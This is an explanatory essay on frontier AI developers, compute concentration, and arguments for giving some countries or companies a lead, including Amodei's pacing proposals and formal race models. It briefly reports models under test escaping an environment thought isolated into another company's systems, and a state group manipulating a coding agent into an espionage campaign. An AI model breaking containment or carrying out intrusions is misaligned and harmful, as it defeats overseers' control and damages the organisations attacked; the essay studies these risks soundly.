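# Should some countries or companies have more influence over frontier AI? The arguments, the evidence and the trade-offs

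## Who builds frontier AI and what influence over it means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the current versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. These models write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Training them takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, so few organisations can do it, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese companies.

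Many people think safety depends partly on which of these organisations leads. Some want democracies to keep their lead over autocracies. Others want the more cautious companies to get ahead of the less cautious ones, or want one public project to replace the many private ones. Each proposal would shift influence over frontier AI, which here means the ability to decide how developers build it, who may use it and what rules apply to it.

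### The developers

A developer is an organisation that trains frontier models. It could be a company, a nonprofit or a state body, though in December 2026 the ones that figure most in the debate are companies:

| Developer | Country | Main models | Kind of organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude | Listed public benefit corporation |
| OpenAI | US | GPT | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control |
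| Google | US | Gemini | Listed company (Alphabet) |
| Meta | US | Muse | Listed company |
| SpaceX, which bought xAI | US | Grok | Listed company |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | Private company with a state-backed shareholder |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Listed company |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi | Private company, planning a Hong Kong listing as of July 2026 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | GLM | Listed company |
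| Mistral | France | Mistral | Private company |

How far American companies lead depends on the measure. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations, covering office work, coding, science and general ability, into one index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led that index in late November with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models in between. Sebastian Raschka's gallery of models lists Mistral Large 4 at 26. Mistral features in the debate more because it is neither American nor Chinese than because of its rank.

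Ordinary users see a much smaller gap. On Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in mid-November with a rating of 1526. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that the highest-placed Chinese model, Kimi K3, came twentieth with 1487. On Arena's Elo scale, a 39-point gap means voters would pick Gemini over Kimi about 56 times in 100. Most everyday questions are presumably too easy to reveal a difference between the two models.

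People usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models in time. Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, a December 2026 overview by 80,000 Hours.

### Where the computing power is

Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, is even more concentrated than the developers' skill. The United States and China are often said to hold about 90% of the compute for frontier AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of how far other countries can build their own AI, cites the Sovereign AI Index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for this figure. The index's text, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, bases it on a June 2025 analysis by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch found that,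 as of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%. GPU clusters are large groups of linked AI chips.

The number is a year and a half old and was rough from the start. The dataset behind it, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's cluster performance. Epoch thought the sample was broadly representative but has since retired the dataset. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because outsiders can verify little about China's data centres.

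A newer estimate gives a lower total. In October 2026, Epoch AI concluded from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI*, which includes this estimate, also shows how uncertain the Chinese figure is. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute, but the plausible range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

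The ratio of American to Chinese compute is therefore about five to one on the 2025 cluster data, seven to one on the customs data and sixteen to one according to 80,000 Hours. These ratios can hardly all describe the same quantity, but all three sources show that the United States has several times as much compute as China and that everyone else together has a small share.

A country's share of chips is only a rough guide to its share of frontier development, and that share depends on whether one counts where chips are, who owns them or who uses them. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, gives a different "90 percent". Its figure is the share of data centres that American and Chinese companies operate, wherever the buildings are, among those that other organisations use for AI work. Chinese developers also train on chips outside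 China. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than their Chinese rivals on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, the consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Epoch AI points out that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the top frontier developers.

### Kinds of organisation

Part of the debate concerns who owns and governs a developer, on the theory that the legal form affects how much weight safety gets.

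A listed company sells its shares to the public, and shareholders normally elect its directors. Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba have been listed for years. Semafor's *Chinese AI unicorns go public* (2026) reported that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, listed on 8 January 2026, the first of China's leading AI startups to do so. Going public does not always spread control widely. SpaceX's listing concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

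Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The Delaware Code requires the directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its founding certificate. Under the same provision, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. The board may therefore give up profit for safety, but a member of the public cannot force it to.

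This gives a lot of power to whoever picks the board. At Anthropic, an independent trust elects the majority of directors through a special class of shares. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on the remaining seats and on shareholder proposals, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a report on the company's stock-market filing. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot control the company.

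A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It has this power with only 26% of the equity, slightly less than the roughly 27% Microsoft held at the time of the October 2025 reorganisation. The Foundation's control is complete on paper, but under that reorganisation all but one of its directors also sat on the board of the business, so they were largely supervising themselves. A second director was due to leave the business's board within a year.

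State projects are a looser category. CNAS counts any government-backed initiative that is explicitly tied to national strategic interests and has material public investment in domestic compute, models or data. By mid-2026 its count had reached 185 projects, and CNAS (2026) found that 67 countries and the European Union backed at least one. Most build data centres, and about a third build or adapt models. None has a model near the top of the rankings. South Korea's A.X K1, which a consortium under SK Telecom trained from scratch with government support, used at most 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

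States also work through private companies. When DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in June 2026, its commercial investors accepted shares with no voting rights and a five-year ban on selling. A state-backed AI fund got voting rights and no such ban, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026). DeepSeek is still a private company, and these terms are not enough evidence to call it a state project, but they show that outsiders can't easily tell the two apart.

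An open-weight developer publishes its models' trained parameters, so anyone can run or change them and nobody can recall them. A company of any legal form can adopt or drop this release policy. Most Chinese developers publish their best models, and Mistral has published models too. Alibaba, long one of the main open-weight developers, kept its new Qwen 4 closed, so outsiders can use it only through a service.

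### Four forms of influence

The most visible form of influence is a technical lead, or how far one developer or country is ahead of the next. A developer with a lead can use the extra time for testing or for getting further ahead. The lead between the top American companies is short. Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index from Gemini 4 Carbon in November, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* treated this as the latest of several changes at the top. The lead between countries is longer, but nobody seems to know how long would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could risk slowing down, and getting no clear answer.

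The companies with the best models often do not own the chips they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Google therefore competes with Anthropic while also being one of its main suppliers.

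Control of access is the power to decide who may use a finished model. The developer of a closed model has this power by default. OpenAI, for example, offers GPT-6 Cyber only to security customers it has approved. Governments can override the developer, as the United States did in June 2026 with a directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore divide the world into "producer states", in practice the United States and China, and "dependent states", meaning all other countries, which are dependent to varying degrees. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control of who can use it.

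Power over rules means deciding what developers must test, disclose or avoid. Legislatures and regulators have this power formally, and companies have some of it in practice by advising and pressuring them. It does not require a strong AI industry. The European Union has no developer near the top of the rankings, but its rules bind any company that sells AI models there.

Different actors often hold these forms of influence. In November, Anthropic had the top-scoring public model, but it rented most of its compute and depended on the US government's consent to serve foreign users. "More influence for the safer developers" could mean more of any of the four forms, and an argument for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

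Investment, talent and purchases by governments and state companies all shift influence over frontier AI, and investment matters most. America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, about 2% of US GDP (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In some places talent is scarcer than money. DeepSeek reportedly sought outside funding largely to stop rivals from hiring away its researchers. Purchases by governments and state companies can keep a developer in business. In the first nine months of 2025, telecommunications companies, most of them state-owned, and other public-sector clients supplied 43% of Zhipu's revenue from models installed on customers' own premises, according to prospectus figures in ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*.

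Export controls hold others back by requiring a licence before goods, technology or access go to foreigners. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends these controls to certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Domestic law can require developers to pass tests or reviews before they release a model. Lobbyists try to influence the people who write the law.

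### Three questions

The case for giving some developers more influence depends on whether they are safer than others and whether giving them more influence would lower the total risk. It also depends on how much doing so would concentrate power, speed up racing and reduce the chances to cooperate.

Giving a safer developer more influence does not necessarily reduce the total risk, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a careful developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 10% chance, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 11.8%. Now suppose the careful developer gets more money and a bigger lead. If the careless one carries on as before, the total stays at 11.8%. If the careful one has to hurry to keep its lead and its own risk rises to 5%, the total rises to 14.5%, although it is still the safer of the two.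 If its success instead pushes the careless one to adopt better practices and halve its risk, the total falls to 6.9%. The effect depends on how the other developer reacts, which nobody can learn by inspecting the careful one.

Any claim that something is "safer" also has to specify the danger, and there are at least three. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can reliably stop them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a small, related incident in which models under test had got out of an environment it believed to be isolated and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski reject the popular description of models "gone rogue". In their view, the models pursued the task they had, and the people in charge had failed to enforce any boundaries.

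Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. In November 2025 Anthropic, a company known for caution, disclosed that a state-sponsored group had manipulated the company's coding agent into carrying out an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

Power concentration means that a few people, companies or states gain control that others cannot check. A developer can cause this harm by succeeding, even if it has no accidents and no criminal customers.

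A developer may be better on one of these and worse on another. Vetting every customer of a dangerous model makes misuse harder, but it lets one company decide who gets the capability. Publishing the weights spreads the capability widely, including to attackers, and prevents the developer from withdrawing the model if it turns out to be dangerous. A state project might guard its models more closely than any startup could, while giving them to a government that already has an army and a police force.

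## The arguments for backing particular developers or countries, and the replies

People who want to shift influence towards certain developers mostly make one of three arguments: that democracies need a lead over autocracies, that a careful company should build what others would build anyway, or that a careful company's success makes its rivals more careful. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made all three, so much of the debate is about his essays. Anthropic would gain if people accepted these arguments, as his critics usually point out.

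### The entente strategy

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, secure its chip supply and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use its AI to become militarily superior, and it would share the AI's benefits with countries that joined. Eventually even the adversaries would do better to join than to compete.

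The reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Whoever has the most powerful AI will have a large military and political advantage.
2. An autocracy would do much more harm with that advantage than democracies would.
3. Democracies can gain a lead and keep it.
4. Powerful AI will do what its builders want.
5. Therefore, democracies should gain a lead and keep it.

Amodei defended the claim about autocracies in a January 2026 essay, summarised in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'*. He argued that China has the clearest path to AI-enabled totalitarianism because it already uses AI surveillance against the Uyghurs and is second only to the United States in AI. A government with powerful enough AI could read the world's electronic communications and find dissent before it forms. It would also need far fewer people to carry out the repression.

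This is a good argument about what might happen inside China, but it doesn't show that other countries are in danger, because a government can oppress its own citizens without trying to dominate anyone else's. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, tried to show the wider danger by saying that the Chinese Communist Party seeks dominance of the most critical technologies and has no interest in coexistence. Even if he is right about the party's intentions, controlling supply chains is very different from conquering democracies.

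The weakest premise is that the AI will do what its builders want. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, attacked it in *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024). He argued that if nobody knows how to control the AI that companies are racing to build, it makes no difference who builds it first, and the competition is a suicide race rather than an arms race. He challenged companies to publish their plans for controlling such AI. A company with a working plan would have little reason to hide it, because if a competitor won, the company would much prefer that the competitor could control its AI.

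Tegmark proposes instead that the United States and China each permit only "tool AI", meaning AI that its developer has shown to be controllable. He wants developers to give numerical limits on the risk, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear reactors must. Nobody has such numbers for advanced AI, so his standard would rule out much of it.

Some supporters of racing, including the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, concede that controlling AI systems much smarter than people is an unsolved problem. Aschenbrenner also wrote that the free world's survival was at stake in the race. The Future of Life Institute replied that if racing might kill everyone, global cooperation on limits could be the more sensible policy even for a government that cares only about Americans.

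*Against racing to AGI*, a paper by Leonard Dung and a colleague, extends this reply. It addresses the view that powerful countries should, out of self-interest, race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Dung and his co-author argue that racing makes nuclear conflict more likely and technical safety research less likely to work. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, and they think cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would bring most of the benefits at a much lower risk.

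If the winner can't dominate the losers, America gains less by winning but also loses less if China wins. The entente strategy then looks less necessary, and a Chinese lead looks less frightening.

### Using the lead to slow down

By September 2026 Amodei wanted the lead for a different purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. AI was doing a growing share of the work of building its successors, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. He was also alarmed by the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

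He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

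Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei did not propose to stop training models, and he said the steps need not happen strictly in order.

Amodei thinks China limits how far the second step can go. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Qian, that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. He therefore wanted the lead to be "as large as possible". To that end, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

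This partly answers Tegmark, since the lead now gives American developers time to work on control, though less than Amodei wants. Suppose Chinese developers are six and a half months behind, as 80,000 Hours estimates, and progress at a steady pace. American developers could stop for six and a half months, or work at half speed for thirteen, before Chinese developers caught up. Either way, they would delay their own progress by six and a half months. Amodei hopes for "even an extra year or two" to improve alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and the present lead would provide about half of the first year.

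The rest would have to come from a bigger lead or from China's agreement to slow down too. Amodei believes his restrictions would widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years, according to People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). That is slow for someone worried about the next 6 to 12 months. The restrictions could keep the lead from shrinking in the meantime, but most of the extra time would come late in that period.

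But China's pace may depend on America's. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that each country quickly picks up or steals most of the other's advances. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the lead would last longer than six and a half months. The essay also argues that safety rules are too small a burden to affect the race much. That may well be true of testing requirements, but a slowdown of a year or two would be a much larger burden.

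Amodei also assumes that American developers are safer. In a passage quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), he wrote that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay, because the incident that alarmed him most happened at an American company, and he says that similar, less severe ones occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

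### How large a lead, and in what

Even a large lead helps safety only if the leader gives up some of it to work on safety, and there is reason to doubt that the United States would. Qian found nobody in Washington who could say how big a lead would be enough. Qian thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical, because people who fear losing to China keep finding new Chinese advantages to worry about.

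They mention electricity, for example, because China generates about twice as much as the United States. But China lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into computing. They also mention talent, although 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian argues that if each reassurance leads to another worry, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

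President Donald Trump's reaction fits her account. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's proposal, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto thought China was too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's position. When Amodei first asked the government to use America's lead to slow down, Trump agreed that the country was ahead but treated this as a reason to keep going. He wanted to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. His position later softened somewhat, and a White House accord on superintelligence advocated steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators.

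Bauschard, who writes about education and competitive debating, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei never explains what it means to lead. America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems, he argues, while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A better model also can't produce a fleet of drones without minerals, factories, engineers and trained military units. A lead threatens someone only if it lets one side do something specific that the other can't counter, such as disabling the other's weapons through a cyberattack, and lasts longer than the gap between two model releases.

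Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* makes the related point that a race has a finish line, whereas nobody knows where AI development is heading. Its author, who worked on the Trump administration's AI plan (which had "Winning the Race" in its title), still thinks it is probably better to arrive before China. So people can reject the race metaphor and still want a lead, though they then have more trouble saying when the lead is large enough to give some of it up.

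Bauschard is more worried about how Chinese leaders would respond to a large American lead. He cites a March 2025 report from FP Analytics, *Foreign Policy* magazine's research arm, which warned that if they came to believe American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This is speculation, but the entente strategy assumes that adversaries will accept a bargain once they are far enough behind, and they could instead decide to fight while they still can.

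### China's objection

The Chinese government answered Amodei within two days. The foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that Guo added the next day that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. He also said that safeguards were needed to keep AI from getting out of control, and that China had just released a new version of its AI safety framework. The commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony".

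Chinese state media made a fuller argument against Amodei's position. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted by People's Daily, called it contradictory because Amodei says a global slowdown needs China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and access to models to widen America's lead. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* said that shutting China out would make loss of control more likely. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that in the same week China's minister of state security warned that "hostile forces" could use AI against China's political system and infrastructure. The minister seems to fear much the same thing from the United States as Amodei fears from China.

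These are interested parties, but some people without a stake in China's position see the same difficulty. In KPBS's report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what safety cooperation would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Falcucci argued in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, that Amodei's language made agreement harder even if his assessment of China was right. Falcucci would rather each side talked about what both stand to lose, as in the Cold War arms-limitation talks.

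In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic replies that the West is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if America has protected its advantage in computing power, presumably because a country that can't win has more reason to negotiate. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, reached nearly the opposite view after DeepSeek matched recent American reasoning models. They saw DeepSeek's success as a reason to collaborate, while Amodei used it to argue for tighter chip controls.

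In September 2026, with its chip controls still in force, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This counts against the strongest version of China's objection, because it shows that some cooperation is possible without lifting the restrictions. But a hotline requires very little of either government, while an agreement to slow down would require a great deal, including that China accept permanent second place if the controls stayed.

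### Someone will build it anyway

The counterfactual argument applies to companies as well as countries. Amodei puts it briefly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: if careful people don't build the technology, they deprive humanity of its benefits or simply leave it to authoritarian powers. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Others will build powerful AI whether or not a particular careful developer does.
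2. The careful developer will build it more safely than whoever would take its place.
3. Its participation will not add more risk, for instance by speeding up the others, than its care removes.
4. Therefore, the careful developer should take part, and people who care about safety should support it.

The first premise is plausible for any one company, since several others are already at the frontier, but everyone in the race can say the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level chip software at DeepSeek and expects AI to match his work within a year. Liu wrote that if he slacked off, other companies' models would improve anyway and still end his career, so he had no choice but to join the arms race. He added that he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu and Amodei use almost the same reasoning to justify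 working for rival developers, and each man's work helps make the first premise true for the other.

The argument can still hold, because a single developer that quits may achieve nothing. But it supports joint restraint at least as well as it supports taking part, because the premise "others will build it anyway" would be false if the others stopped too. Amodei accepts this in principle. He said in 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI* that the world should at least try to agree on a pause, but that any pause would have to include geopolitical adversaries and be verifiable. He did not expect China to be a responsible participant.

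The third premise is weaker, because "others will build it anyway" leaves out when they will build it. A new competitor attracts investment, spreads techniques and gives existing companies a reason to hurry. If a careful company causes everyone to reach dangerous AI a year earlier, they all have one year less for safety research, including that company. It is hard to tell whether this has happened, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without the company.

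Amodei (2026) himself limits the argument, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A purely counterfactual argument would not require Anthropic to stop, since others would presumably carry on. The exception is reassuring, although the company itself would decide when it applied.

### The race to the top

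Amodei responds to the worry about speed by arguing that a careful company can also change what the others do. He calls this the race to the top. In the November essay he says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Amodei says many recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media, and competitors can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

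For this to reduce total risk, recruits or customers have to notice and reward good practices, and competitors have to copy the substance, not just the appearance. The improvement must also outweigh the extra speed that a successful new competitor brings. The first condition is the easiest to believe, although Amodei's evidence is his own hiring experience, and he names neither the companies nor the practices.

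A more public example came in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators and, soon afterwards, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that his company would let independent evaluators in as well. This is the order of events we would expect from a race to the top. But OpenAI had just had the Hugging Face incident and had its own reasons to want outside checks, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic's example mattered.

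Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. This is a weaker claim than the slogan that "you can't do safety from second place". If a company in second place can already influence its competitors, moving to first adds only some influence, while also speeding up AI development somewhat more. The race to the top is therefore a better argument for keeping a careful company in business than for helping it get ahead.

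Amodei doesn't think good examples are enough either. He says the opposite pressure, a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition, is "very real". Most of his November essay outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits on AI that builds its own successors.

### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects less to the plan than to Amodei being the one who proposes it. He believes that Amodei is sincere and calls his three steps potentially good ideas. But he argues that all three benefit Anthropic and that Amodei could revise them whenever they hindered the company. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

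Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors to be there. Evaluators without that backing might be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. The evaluators would work beside people earning several times as much, at a company they might hope to join. Karpf would rather see the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, enforce the law aggressively.

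Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. In his September essay, Amodei had already asked governments to require evaluators at other companies, and in his November essay he asked for binding rules on much more. Karpf is more persuasive when he says that Amodei wants everyone to have to do what Anthropic already does, since such a law would burden Anthropic less than its competitors. Amodei himself says that one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would not have to sacrifice their commercial position. That should make an agreement easier to reach, but it would also keep the current leader in front.

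Chamath Palihapitiya, an American investor, voiced the same suspicion, saying that Amodei was arguing for ending open-source AI and concentrating enormous power with Anthropic. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told *Global Times* that Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheaper Chinese open-source models. These suspicions are a reason to have someone else write the rules and check the evidence, but they don't show that the rules are bad, because a policy can be good for both Anthropic and everyone else.

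### Which danger is larger

Much of the disagreement depends on whether people are more afraid of bad actors controlling AI or of nobody controlling it. An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters. Suppose the harm from losing control of AI is 100 and the harm from an autocratic lead is 50. Suppose also that racing doubles the chance of losing control but, if people keep control, cuts the chance of an autocratic lead from 40% to 15%.

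| Person | Chance of losing control without racing | Chance with racing | Expected harm without racing | Expected harm with racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist about control | 5% | 10% | 24.0 | 16.8 |
| Pessimist about control | 20% | 40% | 36.0 | 44.5 |

The optimist should race and the pessimist should not, even though they agree about China. If an autocratic lead were as bad as losing control, the pessimist would narrowly favor racing, because the expected harm would be 49 with racing and 52 without it. Two people can therefore read the same evidence about Chinese AI and disagree about racing because they have different views on alignment, or because only one of them thinks permanent dictatorship is about as bad as extinction.

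Tegmark would reject this framing of the choice. He argues that even someone who fears dictatorship far more than extinction should not build AI that nobody can control, and neither should China. Both countries could keep building more powerful tools that they do control, with neither able to conquer the other. This works if both governments see the danger and can check that the other is building only controllable AI. The argument also depends on the risk being very high. If losing control is nearly certain, racing is suicide, but if the chance is 10%, racing is a terrible gamble that somebody might still rationally take.

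Amodei's 2026 plan is an attempt to avoid the choice. If democracies can use restrictions to hold their rivals back, they can keep a lead without rushing and lower both risks at once. The plan's success depends on how well the restrictions work and whether China responds by racing harder.

The table also leaves out any harm from a democratic lead. Amodei warned in January that democracies could turn AI surveillance on their own people. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Altman has named excessive concentration of power in one person or company as one of AI's two great dangers, alongside loss of control. Anyone who shares these fears has to add some harm for the cases in which the favoured side wins. Liu, who does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI with everyone, would presumably add a lot.

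## What formal models of AI races say about a safer leader

Backing a careful developer lowers the total risk only if its rivals don't react in ways that add as much risk as it removes. Economists and political scientists have modeled how rivals might react. Their models show which assumptions an argument depends on, though they can't predict what OpenAI or the Chinese government will do. The arguments for a safer leader depend on some fairly specific assumptions.

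### The basic race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later ones build on. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, while the losing teams can't cause one.

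A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

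1. Its chance of winning would rise by ε/µ.
2. Turning a loss into a win is worth s × e, because the winning AI works with probability s and the team values its own success e more than a rival's. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ.
3. The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it would have added ε to the risk of disaster. The expected cost is ε/n.

Every team cuts corners until the gain from doing so no longer exceeds the loss, so safety falls to s = µ/(en). (If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety.) This is a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which grows with the number of teams (n) and their enmity (e). A larger µ reduces the risk because capability then matters more, so teams gain less by cutting corners.

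Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when each team knows its own capability and when everyone knows everyone's. For µ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
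| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners on safety that an uninformed team lacks. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. The reduction is small, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five when µ = 4 and e = 0.5.

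### Does a bigger lead help?

When everyone knows every team's capability, the risk depends on the lead, Δ, the capability gap between the top two teams. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to s − Δ, so winning is worth only s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore gives up if s is at most Δ/e, and the leader can take precautions up to that level without losing.

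With maximum enmity, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, or an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.6 lowers that chance to 40%. This result is the best theoretical support for Amodei's claim that a lead gives developers room to work on safety. But all the teams in the model have the same values, so it supports a larger lead for whichever team is ahead. Halving enmity also does as much good as doubling the lead. The model can't represent Qian's worry that Washington would never use its lead for safety, because it assumes that teams want capability only in order to win.

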